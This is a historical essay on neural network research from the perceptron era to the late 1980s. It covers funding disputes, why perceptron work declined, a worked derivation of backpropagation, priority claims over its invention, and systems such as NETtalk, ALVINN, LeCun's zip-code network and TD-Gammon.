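The Office of Naval Research (ONR), Rosenblatt's sponsor, rarely supported large projects. Marvin Denicoff, who worked there from the mid-1950s, told Olazaran that it had about $40,000 or $50,000 to offer in the 1960s. The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA) could give hundreds of thousands or even millions, but it had chosen to fund symbolic AI. The sociologist James Fleck, whom Olazaran cites, estimated that ARPA provided about 75 percent of all American AI funding in the ten years from 1964, most of it to a few centres such as MIT, Stanford and Carnegie.

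This money also bought computers. SRI had no digital computer for simulating its networks until June 1964, four years into its project, so the group had to build hardware to test an idea, while researchers at the ARPA centres could write a program. ARPA also funded Minsky and Papert's 1967 paper criticising perceptrons, through contracts that ONR administered.

Accounts of how much funding Rosenblatt received differ. Denicoff said that ONR never gave Rosenblatt the kind of money he needed, and that well before the 1969 book Rosenblatt had failed to attract more. Marshall Yovits, Denicoff's predecessor, also remembered small grants and thought ONR might have been Rosenblatt's only source of funding. But at a memorial event in 1971, Richard O'Brien, who headed Cornell's biology division, said Rosenblatt had received "hundreds of thousands of dollars a year" until recently. O'Brien blamed the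 loss on the Mansfield Amendment, a clause in the 1970 defence budget that limited military funding to research with a direct military use.

The figures may not cover the same things. By the late 1960s Rosenblatt was also running experiments on memory transfer in rats and working on a way to detect planets around other stars, and O'Brien may have included grants for that work. O'Brien was also giving a eulogy, so his figure may be imprecise. The two officials are better witnesses on perceptron money because they were describing their own agency's grants, but they were also defending its decisions. None of the three said that Rosenblatt lost his funding because of the book.

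Yovits doubted that more money would have helped, because a large machine built with the components of the time would have been "pointless". His agency did not pay for such a machine, so he had an interest in holding this view. But it fits the technical record, since a larger perceptron would still have had only one trainable layer.

### Block's reply

Of the three main groups, only Rosenblatt's was still working on perceptrons when the book appeared. His colleague at Cornell, the mathematician David Block, replied in a 1970 review. Block accepted the mathematics but objected to what Minsky and Papert had chosen to study. In his view, the simple perceptron was a first step that showed learning was possible, and they had treated this "temporary handhold" as the finished structure. He pointed to work on machines with more layers and with feedback, and wrote that their capabilities were still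 mostly unexplored.

Block also denied that parity and connectedness were fair tests. People cannot see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots. The cover of *Perceptrons* showed two patterns, one connected and one not, that are almost impossible to tell apart by looking. A model of human perception should therefore fail at such tasks too.

This is a good answer for a model of the brain but a poor one for a machine meant for practical use. Given time, people can solve both problems by counting dots or following a line with a finger, and the perceptron had no equivalent. Block turned out to be right about networks with more layers, but he had no method for training them, and after a decade of promises, another was unlikely to change many minds.

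Widrow had a similar complaint. He thought Minsky and Papert had defined the perceptron so narrowly that they could prove it did nothing, while his group had long since moved on to more complicated networks. But he had never found a way to train those networks fully, and by 1969 he had given them up.

### Why the boom ended

Three explanations for the end of the boom are common: that *Perceptrons* destroyed the field, that researchers had run out of methods, and that a better-funded rival school won the argument. The order of events is evidence against some versions of these explanations.

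| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1961 | Hawkins and Minsky publish the main limits |
| 1962 | Rosenblatt lists his open problems, and Widrow reports small tests with two trainable layers |
| 1963 | Minsky and Papert begin their joint study |
| 1965 | Nilsson writes that no efficient training method is known for both layers |
| January 1966 | SRI's last Army contract for MINOS ends |
| 1967 | Minsky and Papert publish the parity and connectedness theorems, and Widrow's group publishes on antennas |
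| 1969 | *Perceptrons* appears |
| 1970 | Block replies |
| July 1971 | Rosenblatt dies in a boating accident on his 43rd birthday |

*Perceptrons* cannot have driven Widrow or the SRI group out of the field, because they left about three years before it appeared. Minsky gave conflicting accounts of whether the book ended perceptron research. He told the journalist Jeremy Bernstein in 1981 that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons and that "our book put a stop to those". But he told Olazaran that the perceptron project was "really dead" by the time SRI took up LISP.

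A weaker version of this explanation holds up better. Minsky had been making the same arguments at conferences since the late 1950s and had advised SRI as a consultant, so his criticism reached people long before the book did. Early researchers told Olazaran that it had an effect by the mid-1960s. The book probably also discouraged people from returning to neural networks. Stephen Grossberg, who worked on them at MIT from 1967 to 1975, remembered the book's effect as "dampening" and Minsky and Papert as hostile. The two had never hidden that concern about funding was one of their motives. Papert admitted to "some hostility" and said they had thought researchers were wasting money on perceptrons. Years later, after neural networks had revived, he and Minsky defended the book in a new epilogue.

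The lack of a training method fits the dates much better. All three groups wanted a general way to train more than one layer, and none found it. Two of them then left. Widrow gave this as his reason for stopping. Rosen gave a broader account, saying that research money was running out and that each small advance was harder than the last. Both men were speaking more than 20 years later, when it was widely known that training hidden layers had been the key, and this may have made them remember the problem as more important than it had seemed. But Hawkins in 1961, Rosenblatt in 1962 and Nilsson in 1965 had all described it at the time.

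Symbolic AI also had many unsolved problems, but it kept its funding through the 1960s. Olazaran therefore attributes the decline of neural networks to the relative strength of the two camps. In this account, the theorems could justify either giving up on neural networks or working harder on more layers, and the first conclusion prevailed because its supporters had ARPA's money, the computers and the leading research centres. In 1963 Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman left neural networks out of *Computers and Thought*, the main collection of early AI papers, saying that their progress was "barely discernible". In a later article for *Social Studies of Science*, Olazaran adds that the official story that neural networks had been decisively refuted helped to make symbolic AI look like the only serious approach.

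Olazaran is right that nobody had proved anything against networks with more layers. But his thesis starts from a principle in the sociology of science that technical superiority results from how a dispute ends and so cannot cause that ending. This rules out the technical explanation before any evidence is considered, and much of Olazaran's own evidence supports that explanation. Widrow did not need ARPA's approval, and he moved to another branch of engineering because his rule worked there. Feigenbaum and Feldman had an interest in their verdict, but symbolic programs were by then proving theorems and playing passable checkers, while MINOS was still making errors on slides it had been trained on.

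The lack of a general way to train hidden layers best explains why the groups left when they did, but the strength of symbolic AI better explains why so few people replaced them. With ARPA's computers, a group in 1965 could have tested many more training rules than one that had to build each machine by hand, though nobody can know whether it would have found the right one. A comparison with Europe gives some support to the idea that the strength of symbolic AI mattered. According to Olazaran, work on neural networks held up better there during the 1970s than in the United States, where symbolic AI was more dominant, even though the leading European researchers could not train hidden layers in general either. The comparison is imperfect because many of the Europeans were studying memory and the brain and did not need their networks to compete with symbolic programs.

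## How backpropagation trains hidden layers, and why it came late

Widrow's procedure for training the madaline worked only because the second layer was a fixed majority vote. Training both layers together requires a rule for changing each hidden unit while the units that depend on it are also changing.

### The problem of blame

Suppose a network outputs 0.56 when the right answer is 0. The output unit is too active. But if a hidden unit outputs 0.62, nobody can tell from that number alone whether it is too high or too low. If its weight to the output unit is positive, the hidden unit pushed the output up and should have been less active. If the weight is negative, the hidden unit held the output down and should have been more active. With several hidden units, many combinations of values would produce the right output, so no single combination is correct.

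The credit assignment problem is working out how much each hidden unit contributed to a network's error. Backpropagation computes how much the final error would change if a hidden unit's output rose slightly, so it doesn't need to find the correct value for that output. This rate of change is always defined as long as each unit's output varies smoothly with its input.

### The derivation

Take a network with one hidden layer and one output unit. Hidden unit j receives each input xᵢ through a weight wᵢⱼ, and the output unit receives each hidden output hⱼ through a weight vⱼ:

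sⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢⱼxᵢ − θⱼ and hⱼ = f(sⱼ)

s = Σⱼ vⱼhⱼ − θ and y = f(s)

The thresholds are θⱼ and θ, and f is the smooth curve 1/(1 + e^−s). Its slope is y(1 − y) for the output unit and hⱼ(1 − hⱼ) for a hidden unit, so it is easy to compute from the unit's output. For one example with correct answer t, the error is E = ½(t − y)².

The rest follows from the chain rule of calculus. When one quantity affects another through a series of steps, the overall rate of change is the product of the rates at each step.

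1. The error changes with y at the rate −(t − y), and y changes with s at the rate y(1 − y). Multiplying these and reversing the sign gives δ = (t − y)·y(1 − y). This error signal is the rate at which the error falls as the output unit's sum rises.
2. A rise in the weight vⱼ raises s at the rate hⱼ. The correction is therefore Δvⱼ = ηδhⱼ, where η again sets the size of the step.
3. A rise in hidden unit j's sum raises hⱼ at the rate hⱼ(1 − hⱼ), and a rise in hⱼ raises s at the rate vⱼ. The hidden unit's own error signal is therefore δⱼ = hⱼ(1 − hⱼ)·vⱼδ.
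4. The correction to a weight into the hidden unit has the same form as before, Δwᵢⱼ = ηδⱼxᵢ.

Each threshold moves by η times its unit's error signal, in the opposite direction. If a hidden unit feeds several later units, step 3 adds up the products vδ for all of them. If there is another hidden layer further down, step 3 repeats with the δⱼ just computed in place of δ.

Step 2 is the Widrow–Hoff rule with one extra factor, the slope y(1 − y). Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams called the Widrow–Hoff rule the "delta rule", so they named their method the "generalized delta rule" in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (1985), the report that became their 1986 chapter.

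### One pass through the exclusive-or network

The hand-built exclusive-or network gets every example right with threshold units. Its single hidden unit detects when both inputs are on. With smooth units and the same weights and thresholds (the old values in the table below), the network outputs 0.30 when no input is on, 0.44 when one is on and 0.56 when both are on. The output is now highest when both inputs are on, although the right answer in that case is 0.

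In the forward pass with both inputs on, the hidden unit's sum is 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5, so it outputs 0.622. The output unit's sum is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.622 − 0.5 = 0.255, so it outputs 0.563. The error is ½ × 0.563² = 0.159.

The backward pass starts at the output unit. Its error signal is (0 − 0.563) × 0.563 × 0.437 = −0.139, which means that its sum should fall. The hidden unit's signal is 0.622 × 0.378 × (−2) × (−0.139) = 0.065. This is positive because the hidden unit acts on the output through a negative weight, so it should be more active. With η = 1, the corrections are as follows:

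| | Old value | Error signal | Arriving signal | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each input to output unit | 1 | −0.139 | 1 | 0.861 |
| Hidden unit to output unit | −2 | −0.139 | 0.622 | −2.086 |
| Output threshold | 0.5 | −0.139 | −1 | 0.639 |
| Each input to hidden unit | 1 | 0.065 | 1 | 1.065 |
| Hidden threshold | 1.5 | 0.065 | −1 | 1.435 |

With the new values, the output for this example drops from 0.563 to 0.424. The output for a single active input also drops, from 0.437 to 0.348, although it should rise, and the total error over the four examples increases from 0.520 to 0.550. In their 1986 experiments, Rumelhart and colleagues therefore added up the corrections for all the examples before changing any weight.

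Starting from small random weights, one of their networks with this layout learned exclusive-or in a different way from the hand-built version. Its hidden unit came on only when both inputs were off, and then switched the output off. The published weights give outputs of about 0.10 for no active inputs, 0.88 for one and 0.11 for two. These are close to the training targets, which were 0.1 and 0.9 because a smooth unit can reach exactly 0 or 1 only with infinitely large weights.

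The weights start at random values because two hidden units with identical starting weights would receive identical error signals and change in the same way, so they would always compute the same thing.

### Why the backward pass is cheap

A more obvious way to find how the error depends on a weight is to change the weight a little and run the network again. Raising one of the hidden unit's input weights from 1 to 1.01 lowers the error from 0.15873 to 0.15808, a rate of −0.065, which matches the result from backpropagation. But each trial run measures only one weight, so the small network, with seven adjustable numbers, would need seven extra runs for every example. The family-tree network would need 576, and a current language model would need billions.

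Backpropagation gets all the rates of change from a single backward pass, because each unit's error signal serves all the weights that feed it. Rumelhart and colleagues noted that the amount of computation in this pass grows with the size of the network in the same way as in the forward pass. *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?* (Griewank, 2012) quotes a more general observation that the optimisation researcher Phil Wolfe made in 1982. Wolfe said that computing a function of n variables together with all its rates of change usually takes 1.5 times as much computation as the function alone, rather than the roughly n + 1 times that many people assumed. Griewank gives a factor of 3 for the standard theoretical case, which counts only multiplications. Neither figure depends on n.

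Backpropagation requires the computer to keep every unit's output from the forward pass until the backward pass uses it, which was a serious burden when memory was small. The saving in computation applies to the slopes of one final number. Finding separate slopes for a thousand outputs could take a thousand times as much computation, but training avoids this by combining all the output errors into one sum.

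### Why the units have to be smooth

Backpropagation fails at step 3 with threshold units, because a threshold unit's slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is infinite. A hidden unit's error signal is therefore zero, no matter how wrong the network's answer is.

Widrow and Hoff avoided this problem for a single layer by measuring the error before the threshold. That doesn't work for a hidden unit, because the next layer receives the unit's output after the threshold. Removing the threshold doesn't help either. A weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum, so a network without thresholds can do no more than a single layer can.

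The units therefore need a curve that is smooth but not straight. The slope of the curve in the example is greatest when a unit's output is 0.5 and falls towards zero as the output nears 0 or 1. Training therefore mostly changes units whose outputs are not yet close to either limit, an effect that Rumelhart and colleagues liked. But the slope is never more than a quarter, and these small factors multiply in networks with many layers, which made training them difficult in the 1990s.

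### Who invented it

Control engineers had most of the method by the early 1960s. Suppose an engineer wants a rocket to arrive with as much fuel left as possible. The flight divides into stages, and the rocket's state at each stage depends on its previous state and on how the engineer steers it. Henry Kelley in 1960 and Arthur Bryson soon afterwards showed how to work backward from the end of the flight and compute how the result depends on the steering at every stage. This is the same calculation as backpropagation if the stages are layers and the steering settings are weights. In *Artificial neural networks, back propagation, and the Kelley-Bryson gradient procedure*, the control theorist Dreyfus (1990) made the correspondence exact by treating all the training examples together as one large control problem.

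These methods still differed from backpropagation. The deep-learning researcher Schmidhuber (2022) points out in *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* that they passed slopes only from each stage to the one before. They didn't handle links that skip a stage, like the direct connections in the exclusive-or network, or save work when most possible connections were absent.

In 1970 Seppo Linnainmaa, a student in Helsinki, described the general method in a master's thesis on how small rounding errors in a long calculation affect the final result. A rounding error in an intermediate result is like a small change in a hidden unit's output, so the same mathematics applies to both. But the thesis did not mention neural networks. According to Griewank, Linnainmaa published some of the results in English only in 1976 and did not promote them as an efficient way to compute slopes. Griewank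 also credits a chemical engineer, Ostrovskii, with finding the method about five years before Linnainmaa. Griewank rediscovered it himself in 1987.

Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, brought the method to neural networks. In *Using ADP to Understand and Replicate Brain Intelligence*, he dates his version to a 1971–72 thesis proposal for a learning system made of several networks. His 1974 thesis proved the general rule but applied it to other kinds of systems. According to *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), the first published description of the method's efficient use in a neural network was also by Werbos, in 1981.

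Schmidhuber credits Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa, who worked in Soviet Ukraine, with the first working method for training networks of many layers, in 1965. They added one layer at a time, fitted each by regression, a standard statistical technique, and used separate data to remove units that did not help. By 1971 they had a network with eight layers. Their work contradicts the claim that nobody could train hidden layers before the 1980s. However, the method avoids having to work out how much each hidden unit contributed to the final error. It fits each layer directly to the correct final answers, so later layers cannot change what earlier ones have learned.

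The other claim concerns Shun-ichi Amari in Japan, who proposed training networks with several layers by gradient descent in 1967. Werbos says Amari doubted that it would work and gave no practical way to compute the slopes. Schmidhuber says Amari and a student trained a network with two adjustable layers on classes that were not linearly separable. Werbos and Schmidhuber both have a stake in the history, but they agree in part, since Schmidhuber also considers backpropagation more efficient than Amari's method. If Schmidhuber is right about the experiment, Amari had solved the problem on a small scale, without the efficient backward pass that makes large networks possible.

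Several people rediscovered the method in the 1980s. David Rumelhart, a psychologist in San Diego, did so in 1982. McClelland told Stanford HAI that Geoffrey Hinton had suggested making error reduction an explicit goal, and that Rumelhart then worked out how to send the error signal backward. David Parker and Yann LeCun published related methods in 1985. Rumelhart and colleagues mentioned both, but not Werbos, Linnainmaa or the control engineers. According to *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), Rumelhart's group learned of Parker's discovery only after making their own, and Werbos's work got little recognition until Parker came across it.

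Schmidhuber complains that some of those who republished the method in the 1980s failed to cite earlier work even in later surveys. His criticism of the surveys is fair, though he acknowledges having an interest in the matter, because much of his history concerns credit for his own group. Hinton does not claim to have invented backpropagation. *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) cites an interview in which he confirmed that many people had found it before him, and in a post that Synced (2020) quoted, he called press reports to the contrary "completely wrong".

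Linnainmaa has the best claim to the first publication of the general algorithm, and Werbos to its use in neural networks. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams persuaded other people to use it by showing what it could do.

### Why it came late

For over a decade after Kelley's article, almost no one connected the backward calculation with neural networks. Werbos then made the connection, but hardly anyone took it up for another decade.

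A belief about the brain explains much of the first delay. Nerve cells fire in sudden spikes, so researchers assumed that an artificial unit should output 0 or 1. Widrow said much later that backpropagation could not have worked with his group's units because their outputs jumped. Werbos argued that many cells fire in bursts whose strength varies continuously, which would justify a smooth unit. He recalled taking this argument to Minsky in the early 1970s. Minsky replied, by his account, that everybody knew neurons produced ones and zeros, and that nobody would believe two non-biologists who said otherwise. The belief was not universal, as Rosenblatt's 1962 book discusses units with continuous outputs, though he did not use them to compute slopes.

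Many researchers also thought of a network as a device for computing logical functions. Hawkins described multilayer networks this way in a 1961 review, and Widrow's majority vote was a logic circuit. If the goal is a true-or-false answer, an output of 0.56 looks like a fault. This explanation is hard to separate from the one about nerve cells, because both lead to the same 0-or-1 units.

Fear of local minima explains the second delay, when people who had heard of backpropagation did not try it, but not why the perceptron groups failed to find the method. A local minimum is a setting of the weights that any small change makes worse, even though a much better one exists elsewhere. Gradient descent stops there, like a walker who only goes downhill and ends up in a high valley. Minsky told Olazaran that he had known of Werbos's idea but considered it impractical, because it was slow and such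 methods usually got stuck. Hinton raised the same objection when Rumelhart showed him the method in 1982, and spent the next few years on Boltzmann machines, networks whose units switch on and off at random. He returned to backpropagation only when these proved even slower.

Werbos had trouble getting a hearing. By his account, his committee at Harvard first doubted the method and later called it too simple for a doctorate. Even Larry Ho, a committee member who had written a standard control theory textbook with Bryson and was an expert on the closest existing method, was unconvinced. Werbos graduated by using the method to forecast nationalism and political assimilation. The title of his thesis, *Beyond Regression*, gave no hint of neural networks. He lent a copy in 1975 to a pattern-recognition researcher, who later admitted that it had got buried on his desk.

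Chance must also have played a part, because so few groups worked on perceptrons that hardly anyone had the opportunity to make the connection. But chance alone would not explain why the method was invented so often in other fields. Its early inventors worked on flight paths, chemical processes and rounding errors, where quantities vary smoothly and it is natural to ask how a small change affects the result. The perceptron groups used units that output only 0 or 1, which made that question less natural. These units are therefore the best explanation for the first delay. For the second, the evidence points more to doubts about local minima and to Werbos's obscurity. Whether the computers of the time could have made much use of the method is a separate question.

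### The paper of 1986

In October 1986, Rumelhart and colleagues published an article of less than four pages in *Nature*. Its main achievement was to show that hidden units could learn useful features that nobody had specified.

In the symmetry experiment, the programmers supplied only the examples and the network's layout. One of the two hidden units learned the weights 14.2, −3.6, 7.2, −7.2, 3.6 and −14.2 for the six inputs, in order. Inputs at equal distances from the middle have opposite weights, so a symmetrical pattern gives a total of zero. The sizes are in the ratio 1:2:4, which gives each of the eight possible patterns on one side a different total that only its mirror image on the other side can cancel. The second hidden unit has almost exactly the same weights with the signs reversed, so any asymmetry turns on one of the two units, which switches the output off.

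The family-tree network was larger, with 24 input units for people and 12 for relationships, three hidden layers, and 24 output units for the answers. Each person had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input marked two people as similar. The first hidden layer had only six units for people, which forced the network to represent them by features they shared. One unit learned to separate the English family from the Italian one. Most of the others ignored nationality, so an English person and the Italian in the same position in the tree had nearly the same representation. The network could then apply what it learned about one family to the other, which is how it could answer questions that were not in its training data. However, the task was unusually well suited to this because the two trees had exactly the same structure.

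The 1985 report describes experiments that bear more directly on *Perceptrons*. Networks learned parity for up to eight inputs. One with four inputs needed 2,825 presentations of each of the 16 patterns, and its hidden units learned to count the inputs that were off, whereas the hand-designed solution counts those that are on. In another experiment, eight patterns had to pass through three hidden units. The network used values of 0.5 as well as zeros and ones, instead of the expected binary code with a different combination of zeros and ones for each pattern. Hinton recalled that when he first tried this task, he did not find the code he expected in the hidden weights and concluded that the method was not much good, until he noticed that the error was zero.

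Rumelhart and colleagues acknowledged that the procedure, as it stood, was not a plausible model of learning in the brain, but they hoped its success would encourage a search for more plausible kinds of gradient descent. They also said it needed more steps than methods that account for how the slope changes. To speed it up, they added a fraction of the previous weight change, usually about nine-tenths, to each new one. This "momentum" helps when the error surface is shaped like a long, narrow ravine, where plain gradient descent bounces between the sides and makes little progress along the bottom.

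They considered local minima the most obvious drawback, since nothing guarantees that gradient descent will find the best weights. But in hundreds of runs on exclusive-or, the network got stuck only twice. Both times it had two hidden units and no direct connections from the inputs to the output, and it output 0.5 for two of the four examples. The *Nature* article reports poor minima only in networks with barely enough connections for their task, and suggests that extra connections provide ways around them. Extra hidden units also made learning faster. Yves Chauvin, a student in the San Diego laboratory, found that exclusive-or took about 245 presentations to learn with two hidden units and about 120 with 32.

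These results answered Minsky and Hinton's objection, at least for small problems. According to the 1985 report, the frequency of local minima was still unknown.

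## What the networks of the late 1980s achieved and the money they drew

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams showed in 1986 that backpropagation worked on small problems they had designed, using networks with at most a few hundred weights. Over the next few years, other groups trained networks with thousands of weights on English text, road scenes, handwriting and backgammon. Conferences filled up, and the US military considered spending $390 million on neural-network research.

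### Psychologists and physicists

The research behind the PDP volumes began with the study of how people read. According to the Golden Goose Award, an American prize for publicly funded research with unexpected benefits, Rumelhart and McClelland discovered in the late 1970s that both were modelling how context affects the way people see letters. The same three strokes can look like an H in one word and an A in another. A program that identifies every letter before it looks for words can't reproduce this effect, but a network can, because its units for letters and words can influence each other at the same time.

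The PDP volumes extended the idea to memory, language and learning. In their account, a network doesn't store a memory like a file but rebuilds it as a pattern from its weights each time. Hinton was to have been the third editor but withdrew in 1985 to work on Boltzmann machines, which he later called "a big mistake". He recalled of backpropagation, "We thought it would solve everything." The Office of Naval Research, which had paid for the perceptron, supported the group along with a private foundation.

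Many physicists came to the field through John Hopfield of the California Institute of Technology. In 1982 he described a network in which every unit connects to every other, with the same weight wᵢⱼ in both directions. Each unit has a value s of +1 or −1. Storing a pattern raises the weight between any two units that agree in it and lowers the weight between any two that differ. Hopfield gave the whole network an energy:

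E = −½ Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ

The units update one at a time. Each becomes +1 if the weighted sum of its inputs is positive and −1 if it is negative. Every change lowers the energy, so the network must eventually settle. Stored patterns usually lie at low points of the energy, so a network started from a damaged copy of a pattern tends to restore the original.

This network has no hidden units and does not learn from its errors. Hopfield estimated that it could store only about 15 patterns per 100 units. But physicists already used the same equations for certain magnetic materials, so they had the tools to analyse it. In a 1989 Popular Science article, reprinted in *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond*, a consultant said that Hopfield had brought neural networks "back from the dead".

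The magazine also gave Hopfield too much credit when it said he had solved the travelling-salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a group of cities. The network that Hopfield and David Tank published in 1985 found good routes through 30 cities, but not the shortest, and two researchers in Edinburgh reported in 1988 that they could not reproduce its results.

### Four networks

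The four systems below show what backpropagation could do with the computers and data of the time. TD-Gammon came a little later, when the boom was already slowing.

| | Task | Weights | Training data | Training time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NETtalk (1987) | Turn text into speech sounds | 18,629 | 1,024 words of a child's speech | A few days | 95% of sounds right on the training text, 78% on new text |
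| ALVINN (version of about 1991) | Steer a van | 3,994 | A few minutes of human driving | About five minutes | 55 mph on highways in light traffic |
| Zip-code network (1989) | Read handwritten digits | 9,760 | 7,291 digits | Three days | About 5% of new digits wrong |
| TD-Gammon (first version, 1992) | Play backgammon | About 8,000 | 200,000 games against itself | Two weeks | Better than commercial programs |

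NETtalk, described in Sejnowski and Rosenberg's *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (1987), was the best known of these networks. It read text through a seven-letter window and had to produce the sound of the middle letter, using the other six as context, such as the vowel that makes a "c" soft. The window moved along the text one letter at a time. The network had 203 input units, 80 hidden units and 26 output units. Most of the output units stood for features of a sound, such as where in the mouth a speaker makes it.

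The network learned early to tell vowels from consonants, but it used the same vowel and the same consonant everywhere, so it babbled. After ten passes through the text, a listener could understand it. Terrence Sejnowski played a recording of this progress to an audience at Columbia University, which applauded, according to Popular Science. He told them the computer had taught itself to pronounce English overnight. The paper mentions a few days of training, but at the speed it gives, ten passes would have taken about one night. "Taught itself" is more misleading, because the training text came with the right sound for every letter. The voice came from DECtalk, a commercial speech synthesiser that turned the network's output into audio.

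The score of 78 percent counts single letters, so if the errors were independent, fewer than a third of five-letter words would come out entirely right. In another experiment, a network with 120 hidden units reached 98 percent on the 1,000 most common English words. On a dictionary of 20,012 words, it scored 77 percent before training on that dictionary and 90 percent after five training passes.

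The same experiment included a network with no hidden units, which reached 82 percent on the common words. One trainable layer, which was all Rosenblatt had, was therefore enough for most of the task, but adding a hidden layer cut the errors from 18 percent to 2 percent.

The neural network ALVINN steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. Dean Pomerleau trained the first version on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads, and in 1989 it drove the van along a campus path at about half a metre per second, slower than walking pace. It did about as well as the best conventional vision systems on the same vehicle. A later version learned from a person's driving. Its input, a coarse camera image of 960 points, passed through four hidden units to 30 output units for different steering directions. Waibel's lecture slides, *ALVINN*, give a total of 3,994 weights, including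 thresholds.

ALVINN learned from a human driver, but a good driver rarely shows how to recover from a mistake. Pomerleau solved this by shifting and rotating each camera image in software, as if the van had drifted, and calculating the steering that would bring it back. *CMU Road Followers, ALVINN YARF MANIAC*, from the VisionBib computer vision bibliography, records runs at 55 miles per hour. However, ALVINN only steered, and a network trained on one type of road could not reliably handle another.

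The zip-code network had the most influence on later designs. In *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (1989), LeCun, Boser and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories used digits from envelopes handled by the Buffalo post office. Each unit in the first hidden layer received input from a patch of 5 by 5 pixels. The units formed 12 groups of 64. All the units in a group applied the same 25 weights to different parts of the image, so the group could detect the same feature, such as the end of a stroke, wherever it appeared.

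Rosenblatt had wanted a machine that recognised features in any position, but he had no way to learn what the features should be. Backpropagation could learn them, because the correction to a shared weight is the sum of the corrections at all its positions. Sharing weights also left the network's 64,660 connections with only 9,760 separate values to learn, which made better use of the 7,291 examples. Networks of this kind are now called convolutional networks.

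The network trained for three days on a Sun workstation, an experiment that a present-day laptop can easily repeat. It misread about 5 percent of 2,007 new digits. A post office can have a person read the doubtful digits, so the share it must set aside to make the rest reliable is a more useful measure. The network had to reject about 12 percent of the digits to get the error on the rest down to 1 percent. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (1989), the same group used a larger network and reduced the rejection rate to about 9 percent for the same error.

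TD-Gammon differed from the other three because nobody gave it right answers. Gerald Tesauro of IBM trained a network to estimate the chance of winning from a given backgammon position. The program tried every legal move for its dice roll, chose the one that led to the best estimate, and then did the same for the other side. After each move it adjusted the weights so that the previous estimate, Yₜ, moved towards the new one. In the simplest version of this method, each weight w changes by

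Δw = η(Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) × ∂Yₜ/∂w

where the last factor is the rate at which Yₜ changes with w, which backpropagation computes. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces Yₜ₊₁. Information about who won therefore spreads back to earlier positions over many games.

The first version of TD-Gammon started with random weights and was given only the rules and the positions of the pieces. After 200,000 games it played better than similar networks that Tesauro had trained on the moves of human experts. He then added inputs based on human knowledge of the game, more hidden units and a short look-ahead search. After 1.5 million games, this version lost to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by one point over 40 games. Experts adopted some of its opening moves. Backgammon suits the method unusually well because the dice force the program to explore many positions, even when it plays poorly.

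### A crowd of newcomers

The American Institute of Physics organised a 60-person meeting in Santa Barbara in 1985. A year later 160 people came to its second meeting, at Snowbird, Utah, and the organisers had to turn others away. Bernard Widrow, who had spent two decades on adaptive filters, was in the audience when a speaker mentioned Widrow's work from 1963. He told Olazaran that nobody recognised him, so he put up his hand and introduced himself.

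The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) held the much larger San Diego conference of June 1987. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DARPA Neural Network Study* (1989) puts its attendance at almost 2,000, while Olazaran gives 1,500. The IEEE's conference the next year drew 2,200. Minsky began his talk there by saying, "Everybody seems to think I'm the devil." The attendance figures from 1985 to 1988 somewhat exaggerate the growth, because the early meetings were small workshops and the later ones were open conferences with trade exhibits.

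The International Neural Network Society grew from 1,200 members at the end of 1987 to 3,500 by 1989. Twenty-five vendors were at the San Diego conference, and by December 1990 an estimated 300 firms worldwide were selling neural-network products. According to The Scientist's *Neural Nets Are Sparking Heated Debates Among Their Enthusiasts*, courses at Caltech and elsewhere had to turn students away.

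Rappa and Debackere (1991), in *The Role of Students in Pioneering New Fields of Science and Technology*, found more than 3,000 people who had published on neural networks in 1988 and 1989. Their earlier estimate for 1988 was 1,200, so the size of the field depends a good deal on how one counts. They sent questionnaires to about 2,000 of the people they found, and 720 replied, three-quarters of them recent arrivals. These newcomers gave more weight than earlier researchers did to the opinions of leading scientists, other people's successes and the availability of funding, and less to their own intellectual interest in the subject.

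Few of the newcomers came from psychology, which had inspired the PDP volumes. Olazaran reports that in the same survey, 34 percent of researchers came from electrical engineering, 19 percent from physical science and 5 percent from psychology and cognitive science.

### DARPA's gamble

In the summer of 1987, Jasper Lupo, a manager at DARPA, asked for position papers on neural networks and received almost 300. DARPA then commissioned MIT Lincoln Laboratory to study the field, with Widrow as director. From October to February, the study's panels heard about 250 presentations. The physicist Richard Feynman asked the panels what other techniques could do the same jobs as neural networks, and how well.

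Networks did not clearly outperform conventional methods in the study's examples. One network learned to tell ten vowels apart in recordings of 67 speakers, with the same error rate as the best conventional classifier. Most applications ran on cheap personal computers and used only a small part of existing simulators' capacity. Yet the panels concluded that hardware was holding the field back, and that without better machines the field would "once again drift off into the wilderness". That conclusion is consistent with the examples only if much larger networks would do things that small ones could not.

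Craig Fields, DARPA's deputy director of research, called its neural-network programme a gamble on the belief that large networks would perform well on large problems. He admitted, "The theory of neural nets is not good enough to support that statement." But Lupo told the 1988 conference that the technology was more important than the atom bomb.

The study led to a proposal for $390 million over eight years, though Widrow had wanted five times as much. DARPA approved $33 million for an exploratory programme. Olazaran says this was for 28 months, while *The Nation* (Los Angeles Times, 1988) reported 17 months. This came to between $14 million and $23 million a year, compared with $49 million in the proposal. A journalist quoted by Olazaran attributed DARPA's caution to the $500 million it had spent on AI in the previous ten years. The programme aimed partly to compare networks with conventional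 methods, a sensible response to Feynman's question.

Funding continued after the first phase. Alspector and Dietterich (2020) write in *DARPA's Role in Machine Learning* that early successes led to a full programme, which lasted eight years in all, and that networks showed "clear superiority" in tests on speech, sonar and target recognition. The article gives no scores for these tests, and Alspector is not a neutral source, since he had designed neural-network chips and served on one of the study's panels. Other American agencies, the European Community and several European governments started their own programmes around the same time.

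### Can a network think systematically?

While engineers were joining the field, some cognitive scientists argued that networks were the wrong kind of theory of the mind. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that human thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that Mary loves Paul can also think that Paul loves Mary. This is easy to explain in a symbolic system, because the two thoughts contain the same parts in different places and the same rule can build both.

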